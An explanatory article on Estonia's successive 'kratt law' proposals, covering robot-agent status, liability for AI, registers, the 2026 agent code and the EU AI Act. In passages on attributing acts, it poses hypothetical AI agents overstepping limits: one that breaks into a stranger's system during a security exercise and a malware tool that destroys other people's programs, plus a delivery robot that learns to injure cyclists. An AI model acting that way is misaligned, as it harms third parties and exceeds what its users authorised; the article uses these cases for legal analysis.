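# Estonia's proposed "kratt law" on the legal status of algorithms and liability for AI

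## The 2017 proposal to make robots legal agents

The "kratt law" is the popular name for a special Estonian law on artificial intelligence (AI), which officials, lawyers and the press debated from 2017 and which parliament never passed. In folklore a kratt is a magical servant made of hay or old household items, according to Invest in Estonia's *AI and the Kratt momentum*, a 2018 article by the state's investment agency. The creature helped people, but they had to keep watch over it, as *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* notes. In Estonian policy the word now means a practical application of AI. People have attached the name "kratt law" to several quite different proposals, and four dates help to keep them apart:

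- October 2017: lawyers at the firm Triniti propose, in an analysis for the government, that registered robots should be able to make some transactions for their keepers.
- May 2019: a group of officials and private-sector experts advises against legal personality for AI and against a separate act.
- August 2020: the Justice Ministry publishes its plan for an act on algorithmic systems.
- April 2026: a government bill on automated administrative decisions enters parliament.

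Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, as humans and companies do. Active legal capacity is the capacity to make valid transactions by one's own acts, and the law limits it for children and some adults. Strict liability is the duty of a person who controls a source of danger, such as a car, to pay for the damage it causes without proof of fault. The later proposals also use two terms from public law. An administrative act is a public authority's decision in a single case that creates, changes or ends someone's rights or duties. Discretion is an authority's power to choose between lawful outcomes by weighing the circumstances.

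### A study of self-driving cars that outgrew its subject

The 2017 document began as a study of highly automated vehicles. Its Estonian title describes an analysis for bringing "SAE level 4 and 5" vehicles into use, meaning cars that drive without human help, either within set conditions (level 4) or everywhere (level 5). K. Turk and M. Pild of Triniti wrote it, according to *Isejuhtiva sõiduki juhi deliktivastutus*, a University of Tartu thesis on drivers' liability (Gerontidi, 2020). The Government Office commissioned the work, and the Economy Ministry's department for transport development and investment was the project partner. Karmen Turk later called it a "white paper" on the legal environment for AI in the conference slides *AI… in our interest for our benefit in our name* (Turk, 2019).

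The most accessible text is a selection of excerpts from the report, *Vastutuse omistamise tehnoloogiate teemaga seonduvad väljavõtted “kratiseaduse” raportist* (Pihlakas, 2018). Pihlakas gathered the passages about accountability, changed the wording slightly in places so that each could stand alone, and added some notes. The account below cites these Estonian excerpts rather than the original, so individual phrases may differ from what Turk and Pild wrote.

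Turk and Pild started with self-driving cars. Under the law in 2017, the driver was responsible for the driving even when the car had full control. After feedback on their work, they focused mostly on general civil law and on rules for robots of every kind. They said lawmakers should regulate as little as possible and as much as necessary, and should not assume that existing law cannot handle a new technology. They argued that without a special act, parliament would have to write new rules for each new machine.

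Parliament created a legal category for pavement delivery robots, the *robotliikur*, in a Traffic Act amendment of 14 June 2017 (Riigikogu, *Liiklusseaduse muutmise seadus*, 2017). The robots could travel at up to 6 kilometres an hour, and their users had to carry liability insurance, as Bloomberg's *Skype's Homeland Grapples With Dilemma of Robot as Legal Person* reported that October. Turk and Pild disliked the amendment's references to sensors and cameras because, they argued, nobody can foresee how future robots will gather information. Their definition covered any device or technology that can function entirely without human control, using information about its surroundings to determine its actions and assess their consequences. They did not consider a surgical robot autonomous, since a human takes part in its decisions, but a trading algorithm could qualify, with the server as its physical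 support. They cited a South Korean act of 2008 on intelligent robots as a precedent for regulating early.

Some of the press mistook this work for a bill. In Emerging Europe's *Estonia Proposes Bill of Rights and Responsibilities for Robots*, Marten Kaevats, a digital adviser in the Government Office, said that the "first full draft of the law" had come out in Estonian on 16 October. He was almost certainly referring to the Triniti analysis, because the file name of its final report is dated 15 October 2017. The analysis contained suggested definitions, which may explain why he called it a draft law. But Maarja Rannama of the Estonian ICT Cluster, an industry group, told the same outlet that the text served as a basis for pursuing legislation. Five months later, the Government Office of Estonia's *Estonia will have an artificial intelligence strategy* (2018) gave the job of writing the bill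 to an expert group that had yet to be set up.

### The four scenarios

Turk and Pild set out four ways to change the law, from a new legal status down to a few amendments on cars.

1. A robot-agent. The owner enters an intelligent robot in a register, and the robot gains limited legal capacity, limited active capacity, or both. It is neither a thing nor a person, and the rules on things or on persons apply to it as the need arises. A robot without this status remains an object, and its keeper is strictly liable for it as a source of danger.
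2. A thing that can convey consent. The robot is in essence a thing, and the rules on things apply to it as they do to animals, unless a statute provides otherwise. Its owner or keeper can nevertheless consent to a transaction through it.
3. A robotics act without agency. Parliament defines the intelligent robot and lays down the rights, duties and liability of manufacturers and keepers. Robots get no capacity, and keepers cannot make declarations through them.
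4. Changes for motor vehicles only.

For a shop that sells to a robot, the result is much the same whether the law treats the robot as an agent or as a thing that conveys its keeper's consent, because the keeper owes the price either way. A robot-agent makes the declaration itself, and the law gives it enough legal capacity for the declaration to be valid, whereas a robot that is a thing only conveys the keeper's own declaration, as a letter would.

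Turk and Pild did not clearly choose between the two. Their closing proposals kept the robot-agent, on condition that it was registered, but treated the intelligent robot as a thing for sale, rental and storage. They also asked parliament to reword the rules on declarations of intention so that an owner's consent to a transaction made through a robot-agent would be valid. They favoured a national centre of expertise, a kind of robotics office, to advise authorities and companies.

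Even the vehicle-only route would have included robots among those who can act in law, though it would not have given them the power to contract. Existing traffic law assumes a driver, and an empty car has none, so Turk and Pild needed a term for the person or thing that starts the automation. They chose "operator" and allowed a robot to be one. *Isejuhtivad sõidukid & kindlustus* (Turk, 2019), a talk on insurance in Tartu, uses the same wording, defining the operator as a person or an intelligent robot that starts the autonomous technology.

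### What a robot-agent could buy

A contract requires declarations of intention from parties able to make them. When software chooses what to buy, at what price and when, its keeper may not know that an order exists, and the seller cannot tell whether anyone is bound by it. Turk and Pild wanted robots to transact in the keeper's name and interest without creating many "floating" transactions, whose validity stays undecided until somebody confirms or rejects them. They took three models from the rules on people with limited active capacity.

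One model is guardianship. An Estonian court can appoint a guardian for an adult, and the law then presumes that the adult's capacity is limited within the guardian's remit. The keeper would similarly be the robot's guardian for everything except a list of transactions that the robot may conclude alone. A second model is consent. The robot has limited capacity in every situation, and a transaction made without the keeper's prior agreement is void unless the keeper approves it later. The third is the "pocket money rule", which also applies to children's purchases. The keeper gives the robot a sum of money, and the robot may make any transaction that the sum covers.

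None of this helps a seller who cannot see a robot-agent's limits. Turk and Pild therefore wanted a register of robot-agents that people could consult in real time. It would show the permitted transactions, the scope of the consent or the monetary limit.

Suppose that a keeper registers a household robot with a limit of 100 euros, and the robot orders goods for 150. The seller checks the register and sees the limit. The order exceeds the keeper's standing consent, so it is void unless the keeper approves it afterwards, in which case the keeper owes the full 150 euros. Without that approval there is no contract, presumably not even for the first 100 euros' worth, and a seller who shipped the goods anyway did so knowing the limit. The result could change under the other models. A keeper who had agreed to this purchase in advance would owe 150 euros at once, and if the register listed groceries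 as a permitted transaction with no price limit, a 150-euro grocery order would be valid.

The example also shows why the register had to work in real time. If the limit works like a child's allowance, a robot that spends 60 of its 100 euros in the morning has 40 left in the afternoon. A seller relying on yesterday's figure would accept a second order for 60 euros that the consent no longer covers. The register would therefore have to track the robot's spending as well as its owner and permissions.

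The government is again considering a similar measure. In the Estonian Government's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed "AI ID codes", which would let a person or company restrict an AI agent to viewing data, for example, or to acting within a set financial limit.

Estonian law defines legal capacity as the ability to acquire civil rights and duties, and every person has it equally and without limit. A robot-agent with limited legal capacity but no personhood would not fit that scheme, and the formula "legal and/or active capacity" left this problem unresolved. Active capacity alone would probably have been enough, because the robot was to contract for its keeper and did not need to own or owe anything itself.

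### Why the robot was to be neither a person nor a wrongdoer

Turk and Pild stated that they were not analysing a new kind of person. They considered personal status for robots neither necessary nor sensible, then or in the foreseeable future. They argued that a robot, however intelligent, carries out a task set by its manufacturer or keeper, and that the law can treat such conduct as representing somebody. They added that natural persons are human beings, which robots are not, and that even companies can act only through the humans who represent them. The point about companies is weaker than the argument from the robot's task, because it describes current law, which a new status would change. The argument from the task would fail only if robots came to pursue goals that nobody had given them.

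Turk and Pild reasoned similarly about free speech. They thought the question, at least at first, was whether human readers and listeners have a right to receive the information, rather than whether robots should have freedom of expression as companies do.

Active legal capacity belongs to the law of transactions, and other branches of law use different tests for fault. In criminal law, the test is whether the accused can know society's norms and act accordingly. In tort law, which deals with compensation for wrongful damage, it is whether the wrongdoer can understand that an act is unlawful. Turk and Pild saw no reason to think a robot would have either ability in the foreseeable future. Since the law would recognise a robot's conduct only in the interest of its keeper, the robot would not be subject to tort or criminal law, and responsibility for damage would remain with keepers and manufacturers.

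Pihlakas's excerpts include the objection that the state prosecutes companies, which are no more self-aware than robots. Turk and Pild still kept to their view. Their remark about companies suggests the reply that a company acts through people, and a court can consider what those people knew and intended, but there may be nobody who intended a robot's unforeseen act.

Turk and Pild found the comparison with animals more difficult. Legal scholars had proposed it for two reasons. The keeper of an animal can be liable without fault, and a similar rule for robots would help victims whose cases fall outside the ordinary rules on dangerous objects and defective products. Animal protection law also offered a model for banning the mistreatment of robots, for the sake of human morals. Turk and Pild repeated a warning from the literature that technology has no sensations or instincts and, unlike an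 animal, does not act of its own will. They also noted that some of the argument came from American scholars and did not automatically apply in Estonian law. Their most concrete objection was that the Estonian civil code defines a "thing" as a corporeal object, so the analogy works only where there is hardware and does not cover chatbots or stock-exchange algorithms, which have no body of their own.

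Yet Turk and Pild's closing proposals return to the animal analogy, applying the rules on things to the "autonomous or self-learning" side of a robot as they apply to animals. This is hard to reconcile with the doubts about that analogy, unless it is a drafting technique. Estonian law already has a formula for property that moves by itself, and Turk and Pild could reuse it without claiming that robots resemble animals.

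### "Electronic persons" and the public debate

The European Parliament had gone further eight months earlier. In a non-binding resolution of 16 February 2017, it asked the European Commission to consider a separate legal status for robots. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become "electronic persons" with their own rights and duties, including the duty to compensate for damage they cause. Turk and Pild discussed this passage, along with the 2014 guidelines of RoboLAW, a European research project, which allowed for giving robots a status like a company's in limited cases, so that a robot could itself be party to a contract. For a victim, the most important difference is that an electronic person would itself owe compensation, and would need assets to pay it, while a robot-agent would owe nothing. In an open letter in April 2018, a group of AI and robotics experts called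 for the Parliament's idea to be discarded on technical, legal and ethical grounds.

Estonian officials did not always distinguish between making robots legal agents and giving them legal personality. In early October 2017, Siim Sikkut, who ran the government's IT strategy, told Bloomberg that there were advantages in raising AI to the same legal level as natural and legal persons, which would mean legal personality or something close to it. The proposal Bloomberg described was for a robot-agent, with a status somewhere between a legal person and someone's property. Sikkut hoped for rules "within a couple of years" and thought Estonia could be a trailblazer, but the Economy Ministry first had to gather political support. Triniti was cautious, and remarked that giving robots personal rights and responsibilities went against "Europe's humanist history of law".

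Kaevats stayed closer to the analysis, telling Emerging Europe that the aim was to give every AI "representative rights" so that it could buy and sell on its owner's behalf. Kaevats said that the government believed in legislating on liability for AI and bots, but conceded that many people did not see the need. Emerging Europe nonetheless reported that the draft would give "human" liabilities to all bots, including smart teddy bears and refrigerators, which is close to the opposite of what Turk and Pild had written about fault. Headlines added to the confusion. Bloomberg described a dilemma in its headline, but *The Independent* ran the same reporting as *Estonia plans to give robots legal recognition* (Ummelas, 2017), as if the decision had already been made.

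By spring 2018 officials had shifted their emphasis from purchases to responsibility. When the Government Office of Estonia announced the expert group in March, it described kratts as "fully autonomous information systems" and wanted a bill to permit them in all areas of life. Kaevats now called algorithms a black box whose creator is not always sure why they reached a decision, and asked who is responsible for the results. According to Invest in Estonia, a year into the debate opinion leaned towards one general law on liability for algorithms rather than separate rules for each sector, and the most discussed idea was a separate legal status for algorithms, "similar to companies". Turk and Pild had advised against such a status. Invest in Estonia expected a draft bill in parliament by June 2019, three months later than the date Emerging Europe had given.

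## The 2019 expert review that rejected legal personality and a separate act

In May 2019 the expert group, known in English as Estonia's AI Taskforce (2019), told the government that Estonia needed neither a "kratt act" nor a new legal status for AI. The group's first listed task had been to prepare draft legislation, and Invest in Estonia had expected a bill by June 2019, but none came. Most of the group's report covered funding, data and training for kratt projects, and section 6.4 dealt with the law.

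Some of the people who had publicly promoted the 2017 ideas belonged to the group that advised against them. Siim Sikkut, who had spoken to Bloomberg in 2017 about the advantages of giving AI the legal status of persons, chaired the group. Marten Kaevats was a member, and Maarja Rannama was an alternate for the IT industry association. The other members came from the ministries of economy, justice and education, several state agencies, three universities, the consultancy EY and the technology companies Veriff and MindTitan.

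The Government Office put the legal analysis out to tender in October 2018, according to *Kuidas elada koos krattidega?* ("How to live with kratts?") by Kerikmäe, Minn and Pärgmäe (2019). Tallinn University of Technology (TalTech) carried it out with the law firm Tehver & Partnerid between December 2018 and April 2019. The team looked for existing rules that hindered the use of AI, assessed likely effects and future problems, and then worked on the outline of a possible bill. It compared countries with similar legal systems and interviewed companies that build or use kratts. The legal working group included 14 people from TalTech, officials from most ministries and a few company representatives. Roland Pihlakas, who had made the excerpts from the Triniti analysis, was a member, but Turk and Pild were not.

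### The case against a new status

The group argued that kratts are human tools and will remain so for the foreseeable future. They perform tasks that people set and express people's intentions, directly or indirectly, even when people seem to have given them a great deal of freedom. Nobody knows of a "super agent" that operates independently and has its own intentions, so the law should continue to address humans. Making an AI agent a subject of law would create "illusionary legal certainty" and would not solve the problem of liability.

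The group's claim that kratts are tools does not by itself justify rejecting a separate act or legal personality. Cars are also tools, and they have a Traffic Act. One of Turk and Pild's four scenarios was a robotics act that gave robots no agency. A company is an instrument of its owners, but the law makes it a person because separate assets are useful. The group's finding that existing law, with amendments, could handle most cases is a better reason for doing without a kratt act. But the group wanted quite a few amendments to administrative, civil and criminal law, so its disagreement with supporters of a kratt law was partly about whether to put them in one statute.

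The premise about intentions is harder to apply when a kratt does something that nobody wanted. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to attack a simulated network as a security exercise, but somebody has mistakenly connected the agent to the internet, and it breaks into a stranger's system.

Strictly speaking, the group's premise would still hold in such a case, because the agent was pursuing a task that people had set. But nobody intended it to break into a real system, and it is a stretch to call the break-in an indirect expression of anyone's will. Turk and Pild had imagined something similar in 2017. One example in Pihlakas's excerpts is a program that protects a device from malware. It learns that it can enter a site it classes as dangerous and destroy suspicious programs there, although they are other people's property.

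Attribution does not depend on the premise. Treating a kratt's act as its user's act assigns responsibility without any claim about anyone's state of mind. Employers commonly answer for the wrongs of their employees, who plainly have wills of their own, and keepers answer for their animals. Attribution requires an identifiable user whom a court can reach, so it would fail for software whose operator has vanished, whether or not the software had intentions. The group could have left out the super agents and reached the same conclusion with a stronger argument.

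The argument about illusory certainty is stronger. If a kratt owes compensation and owns nothing, the victim wins a judgment and collects no money. If the law obliges somebody to give the kratt assets or insurance, a human still pays, and requiring the user to insure would achieve that without creating a new legal person. This is a good objection to the European Parliament's "electronic persons", but it does not apply to the robot-agent, which would never have owed compensation.

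Turk and Pild had recorded the views of scholars who wanted robots to bear civil liability. These scholars argued that some of a robot's decisions have no connection with the will of its master, teacher or creator. A related proposal was a fund to compensate people harmed by robots. That would partly answer the objection that robots have no money to pay damages, and a single solvent debtor could help when a keeper, a manufacturer and several programmers blame one another. However, a state can set up such a fund without giving robots legal personality.

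Pihl (2020) dissented more mildly in *The Risks and Challenges of Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence*, a bachelor's thesis that Kerikmäe supervised at his university. Pihl agreed that AI did not yet need personhood or agenthood but recommended considering a separate category for it. Pihl borrowed John Locke's idea that equal faculties justify equal treatment, and conceded that Locke was writing about members of one species. This part of the thesis concerns future machines with human-like abilities, so it has little bearing on who should have been liable for a kratt's mistakes in 2019.

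### Whose act is it?

When a public authority uses a kratt to exercise public power, the group wanted the law on state liability to treat the kratt's acts as the authority's own. The authority could not avoid liability by pointing to the developer's mistake or to errors in the data. If it had not taken sufficient measures, before and during use, to make sure that the kratt worked as required, the damage would count as wrongful. The position is less clear when an authority tests and monitors its system properly but it still harms somebody.

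Estonia's AI Taskforce also wanted the law to treat the actions of a private user's kratt as the user's own. Kerikmäe and colleagues more cautiously called a general rule of this kind worth considering. They thought such attribution would increase people's trust in the state and in the use of kratts.

Such a rule would also deal with the problem that Turk and Pild had devised the robot-agent to solve. If the household robot with a limit of 100 euros orders goods for 150, attribution treats the order as the keeper's own, so the seller does not need to consult a register. Read literally, the rule would make the keeper owe the full 150 euros despite the limit. Attribution would therefore mostly protect the people who deal with keepers, whereas the 2017 design protected keepers who set limits.

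The TalTech study raised further contract questions without settling them. One was whether an algorithm could count as a standard contract term, which a consumer could challenge in court as unfair. Another was how anyone could check that a company had performed a contract if the algorithm was secret.

### Strict liability, producers and proof

Even if the act that caused the damage is attributed to the user, the user may still have a defence. Where liability depends on fault, the user can argue that reasonable care would not have prevented the accident. That argument is unavailable under strict liability, which section 1056 of the Law of Obligations Act applies to sources of greater danger. According to the group, only force majeure then excuses the person responsible. Lawyers in many countries associate such danger with motor vehicles, buildings, nuclear power plants and certain electrical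 equipment.

The group accepted that the same doctrine could in principle cover AI. It also held that those who benefit from self-learning software should bear the risk of its errors, even when the system is unpredictable. But it saw no immediate need for a special rule, arguing that software is not dangerous in itself and that courts should decide case by case whether a particular kratt is a source of greater danger. For sensitive uses such as medical applications and service robots, however, it suggested considering stricter liability, by analogy with the rules on animals, roads and medicines, at least where an error could kill or permanently injure somebody.

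Kerikmäe and colleagues use "super-kratt" in two senses, which makes this part of the argument harder to follow. The first is a machine with a will independent of any human's, which they considered impossible in the near future. The second is a kratt dangerous enough for strict liability, and they thought such kratts were growing in influence. A medical system can be dangerous without having a will, and only the danger matters for compensation.

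Turk and Pild had been less hesitant, arguing that the strict liability of a vehicle's keeper already covers the risk of automation, whether the cause is improper use or a technical defect. Some Estonian legal writing had suggested exempting self-driving vehicles because buyers would not want to be liable for a car they could not control. Turk and Pild disagreed and thought compulsory motor insurance would make the risk acceptable, although it does not cover the keeper's own losses. They would also have treated any intelligent robot without agent status as a source of greater danger. The 2019 advice gave injured people less certainty on this point than the 2017 proposal, because they would find out only in court whether the rule applied.

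A producer is liable under section 1061 when a defective product kills or injures somebody. A product is defective if, among other things, it is less safe than a person may reasonably expect. Turk and Pild thought this covered programming errors, even those that remain after the most careful development. But section 1065 requires the injured person to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, and both reports found this a serious obstacle. Turk and Pild considered putting black-box recorders in cars, and asked who would own the data and when producers would have to hand it over. Estonia's AI Taskforce warned that the technology might make proof impossible for a consumer and recommended reviewing the burden of proof. Kerikmäe and colleagues advised waiting for the European Commission's work before changing producer liability.

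The group also described the defence in section 1064. A producer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market. EU law allowed member states to remove this defence, and five had done so to some extent, two of them for all sectors.

The group suggested voluntary or compulsory liability insurance for high-risk devices that leave little room for human control. The TalTech team found mainly that insurance reduces risk and encourages innovation. Turk and Pild, however, had asked how an insurer can use past accidents to price a policy when the algorithm changes after each one.

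Luik and Kinkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Non-Contractual Liability*, return to insurance for fully autonomous vehicles. They worry that the driver of such a vehicle may not be liable for an accident, which could leave the vehicle outside ordinary motor insurance. They would adapt the existing compulsory scheme rather than create a parallel one. They call attributing liability to AI itself controversial and think the problem has other solutions for vehicles.

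### A delivery robot injures a cyclist

Suppose a delivery robot has crossed the same cycle path hundreds of times and has learned not to stop, because cyclists have always braked for it. Then a cyclist does not brake, hits the robot and breaks a wrist. Nobody programmed or predicted the robot's habit. Turk and Pild gave a similar example of a car that does not stop at a junction because it calculates, from what it has learned, that it has right of way.

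Under the law as the two reports described it, before the EU revised its rules on product liability, the cyclist could sue the company that uses the robot, with the best chance under strict liability. The cyclist would have to prove the injury, show that the robot caused it, and persuade the court that the robot is a source of greater danger. The company would reply that a machine travelling at 6 kilometres an hour is not comparable to a car. If the court agreed, the claim would depend on fault, and the robot's unpredicted learning would be a credible defence unless the company had ignored earlier near misses. The proposed attribution rule would stop the company from blaming the robot, but it would not remove this defence. The liability insurance that delivery robots must carry would help with payment only if somebody was liable.

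The cyclist could also sue the producer without proving fault. A robot that learns to ignore cyclists is probably less safe than people are entitled to expect. To prove this, the cyclist would need logs and technical evidence that they do not have, and the producer could then invoke the defence in section 1064. The cyclist's best answer would be that the defect was not this particular habit but the robot's freedom to learn such habits, which the producer knew about.

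Robot-agent status would have added almost nothing to these claims. Turk and Pild did not think robots could be liable in tort, so the cyclist would have had the same two defendants. The status might have weakened the claim against the company, because the scenario that created robot-agents expressly imposed strict liability only for robots without that status. If the robot had driven off, the register could have helped the cyclist find out whose it was.

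### Crimes committed through a kratt

The group's proposals on criminal law do not fit well with its view of kratts as tools. Estonian law recognises committing an offence through another, which the English report calls "instrumental execution". According to Kerikmäe and colleagues, only a human being can currently be the instrument. The group proposed extending the concept to kratts and expected this to solve most problems of attributing a kratt's act to a person or company. But somebody who breaks into a house with a crowbar commits the burglary directly, so a prosecutor does not need the concept for ordinary tools. Extending it to kratts implies that they are not quite ordinary tools. Turk and Pild had already listed the use of a dog, a child or a machine as comparable examples.

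When a company benefits from a kratt's act, the group wanted the law to attribute the act both to the company and to the manager or representative with the most immediate control over the kratt's use. The group also proposed making it an offence to create a kratt that poses a threat to property or the environment, which, as worded, could cover many ordinary machines.

None of this would work well in the cyclist's case, because nobody used the robot to injure anyone. Turk and Pild had worried about this kind of gap, where the robot cannot be guilty and the keeper could not have foreseen what it did. They suggested that a keeper might be guilty if the result was foreseeable, for example after refusing software updates. They also pointed to Germany, where producers' duties to test products and respond to reports of harm carry over into criminal law.

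### The rejected register and the 2026 agent code

Estonia's AI Taskforce also advised against a central register of autonomous technologies that are not subjects of law. It called such a register "unreasonable anticipatory regulation" and preferred open standards and the exchange of information. This fit the rest of its advice, since the 2017 register was meant to show sellers what a robot-agent could agree to, and there would now be no robot-agents. But a register can also help people find whoever is responsible for a machine, and open standards do this less well.

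The government has now returned to the idea of a register, this time for software agents. On 12 November 2026 the cabinet approved a bill to amend the Public Information Act so that people can register a unique "agent code" for software acting on their behalf (Teige, *Estonia's Code for AI*, 2026). Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, presented the bill. It is meant to make clear whether a person or an AI agent is acting, and to ensure that the agent's actions are safe, controllable and linked to a particular person, according to the Russian-language business paper Деловые ведомости (*Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику*, 2026).

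The plan had changed since the summer. In June the press described it as an identity for machines. *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers* (Stan, 2026) reported that people would no longer have to hand a bot their entire digital identity, and *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Aldane, 2026) reported that the government wanted to track decisions made by AI. By October Vahtras was stressing that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, according to *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (Daily Baltic, 2026), which summarised reporting by the public broadcaster ERR. The draft had also become narrower. The government had originally planned to let both individuals and companies register agents, with several agents per person, but now only individuals could take part at first, with one agent each.

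The 2017 register was meant to give robots limited capacity to make contracts. The October draft gave the agent no such capacity and only linked a code to a person in a shared register, so that authorities could check on whose behalf the agent was acting. A seller with access to that information would learn who was behind a 150-euro order, but not whether the agent was allowed to spend that much, which the 2017 register would have shown.

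Cybernetica, an IT company that helped to design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous if adopted in that form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, told ERR that registration alone would not make an agent secure. The agent would also have to prove its identity and sign about as securely as a person does with an Estonian ID card. If people gave broad powers to a weakly protected agent, they could lower overall security. By the deadline, the State Chancellery had approved the draft but no ministry had. The cabinet backed the bill less than three weeks after Daily Baltic's report.

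The code would identify a person to whom the law can attribute an agent's acts, which the 2019 approach requires. Its reach would be limited at first, because the company in the cyclist's case could not register its robot under the October draft. A code can also show whose agent placed an order without showing that the person approved it. Teige says the harder question is who authorised an action. That question would matter less under the general attribution rule that the group proposed for private users, because the user would be responsible whether or not they had approved the action.

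## The Justice Ministry's 2020 plan for an act on algorithmic systems

On 25 July 2019 the Estonian cabinet adopted an AI action plan for 2019–2021, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020). In line with the expert group's advice against a separate act, the cabinet asked the Justice Ministry for a bill amending existing law. In April 2020 Pilving and Mikiver, writing in the Estonian courts' yearbook, still expected such a bill to reach parliament by June. But on 14 August the ministry published a plan for a separate act, *Algoritmiliste süsteemide mõjude reguleerimise väljatöötamise kavatsus* (2020). Mikiver, an adviser in the ministry's public law division, was the official responsible for the plan.

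### From the status of robots to the rights of people

The subject had also changed since 2017, when Turk and Pild asked how a robot could make a valid purchase. The ministry wanted to protect fundamental rights, such as privacy, equal treatment and human dignity, when software assesses people or makes decisions about them. It had no interest in giving software a legal status.

The ministry wrote about "algorithmic systems" and not only about kratts, which it defined as autonomous software that can learn. It took the wider term from the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1* (2020), which covers applications that sort data, recommend or decide. The ministry saw no reason to leave out software that follows fixed rules, because such software can also wrongly deny somebody a benefit.

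Most of the ministry's evidence came from abroad. In Spain, 500,000 people did not receive an electricity subsidy after an algorithm made the decision, and a lawsuit over publishing its code was under way. In Sweden, a faulty algorithm halted payments to 70,000 unemployed people, and its error rate later turned out to be 10–15 per cent. The Austrian employment service's algorithm marked down women, disabled people and anyone over 30, and it counted children against mothers but not fathers. A school operator in Houston had used an algorithm to end teachers' contracts and could not explain in court how it worked.

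These cases show that such errors can affect very many people, but the ministry said little about what went wrong in each. We cannot tell from the Swedish figures how many people lost money they were owed. If the error rate applies to the halted payments, the number would be between 7,000 and 10,500.

Existing law had also dealt with some of the failures. In February 2020 a Dutch court stopped the state's automated scoring of people for fraud risk, and Poland had already abandoned a system that broke data protection rules by profiling the unemployed. One could argue that Estonia needed better enforcement more than a new act. The ministry's best answer was that people cannot defend their rights if they do not know that an algorithm has assessed them.

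The Estonian Ministry of Justice admitted that it had no data showing widespread violations by systems in Estonia, and said it was planning for possible future risks. The lack of data is only weak evidence that violations were rare, though. The government had aimed to have 50 AI systems in the public sector by 2020, but authorities had no duty to register the systems or their effects, so nobody had a central overview.

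### The case for a separate act

The ministry considered adding the new rules to an existing act but found none that was suitable. The acts on administrative procedure, public information and the civil service do not bind companies. The Personal Data Protection Act does not cover equal treatment or data about companies, and the Equal Treatment Act seemed the wrong place for rules about a tool. The EU and the Council of Europe had published criteria for trustworthy AI, such as human control and explainability, but these were only recommendations, and the ministry feared they would not be met in practice.

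The ministry also argued that fundamental rights have some effect between private parties, so the state must also protect people from high-risk private systems. It rejected the alternatives in a few lines: informing the public, increasing funding, making better use of existing law, and doing nothing.

This reasoning shows that no single existing act could hold all the rules, but not that amending several acts would have failed. The expert group had recommended such amendments, and the ministry did not discuss that advice. The ministry's own outline included changes to an existing law, the Administrative Procedure Act, on automated administrative acts. A better argument for one statute is that it would give public bodies and companies the same definition of high risk and the same supervisor.

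### The outline, applied to a tool for jobseekers

The ministry did not want to burden harmless software. It compared such software to a toy drone that can fly only a few metres indoors, which nobody would ask an aviation authority to supervise. A few duties would still apply to every algorithmic system. Its user would have to make sure that it complied with the law throughout its use and respected fundamental rights, and anyone who trained AI on personal data would have to take measures against discrimination. People would also have to know when they were talking to a human-like chatbot.

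Most of the outline concerned high-risk systems. In the public sector, these were mainly systems that profile people or help make decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. A private system would be high-risk if it had comparable effects on the rights of a person or business, could cause considerable damage or endanger life or health, or had consequences that people could not reasonably avoid.

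The Unemployment Insurance Fund's profiling model, for example, was meant to estimate each client's risk of long-term unemployment and help choose the form, frequency and content of counselling, according to AlgorithmWatch, which also reported that the expert group had described the model as already in use. Under the outline, the model would be high-risk because a public body uses it for profiling, even if a counsellor makes every decision.

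The Fund would first have to write an impact assessment, similar to the one that EU data protection law requires, and set out its safeguards against the risks it found. After the Austrian case, one obvious question would be whether the model treats mothers and fathers alike. The Fund would also have to tell clients beforehand about the model's logic, its possible consequences, and their right to speak to a person and contest a decision. The ministry left room for exceptions. It cited German tax law, which keeps details of risk management secret where publishing them could endanger fair taxation, though such secrecy is harder to justify for counselling the unemployed.

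The Fund would have to keep the model under "continuous human oversight" while it was in use. The ministry meant risk management and periodic validation, and did not expect an official to review each decision in advance. A validation might compare last year's predictions with who actually found work.

If the model wrongly labelled 20 out of 100 mothers of young children as likely to stay unemployed, but only 45 out of 900 other clients, the error rate would be 20 per cent for the mothers, 5 per cent for everybody else and 6.5 per cent overall. A validation that did not compare groups might find the overall rate tolerable and would miss the problem. Even a careful validation might come months after a wrong score had sent a client to the wrong service, and that client would have to rely on the notice and the right to object.

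The Fund would have to keep records for a fixed period. The outline did not settle which records or for how long, but the ministry referred to European Commission proposals on descriptions of training data, technical documentation and logs. An unnamed supervisory authority would handle complaints, and the ministry would consider sanctions. The ministry had called the registration of kratts an important question, but the outline contained no register. It left the use of AI in criminal proceedings and defence, and the mass processing of data by law enforcement, for separate analysis.

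### Why no bill followed

The ministry expected high-risk systems to become more expensive for businesses, which would have to meet the new requirements and periodically validate systems that learn. It also expected developers to need more time. It hoped that the rules would increase trust and so enlarge the market. It did not yet know how many existing systems authorities would have to change.

More seriously for business, it also recognised that Estonian requirements could fragment the EU's single market and make companies less competitive if they differed from those elsewhere. This is probably the strongest objection to the plan for developers in a small country who want to sell abroad, and careful drafting could not have removed it.

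The Estonian Ministry of Justice planned to consult on a draft in the first half of 2021 and to have the act in force in 2022. In April 2021, midway through the consultation period, the European Commission proposed an AI regulation for the whole EU. The Estonian government then gave up on a general national law and joined the EU negotiations, according to *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison*.

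This explanation is convincing because the Commission's proposal met two of the ministry's main concerns. It would turn recommendations into binding rules and apply the same rules across the single market. An EU regulation also applies directly in every member state and prevails over conflicting national law, so Estonia might have had to rewrite its own act within a few years. Later policy followed the same course. *Estonia* (2026) describes a national AI strategy for 2024–2026 that mainly implements existing law, with no major legislation planned except reforms to administrative procedure.

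### The EU AI Act as a replacement

The EU AI Act covers most of the outline's duties, often in more detail. It divides these duties between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use the systems.

| Duty in the 2020 outline | Closest rule in the EU AI Act |
|---|---|
| Measures against discrimination when training on personal data | Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias |
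| Written impact assessment for every high-risk system | An assessment of effects on fundamental rights, mainly for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some credit and insurance uses |
| Notice to people | Disclosure that a chatbot is a machine; notice when a high-risk system helps to decide about somebody; a right to an explanation of some decisions |
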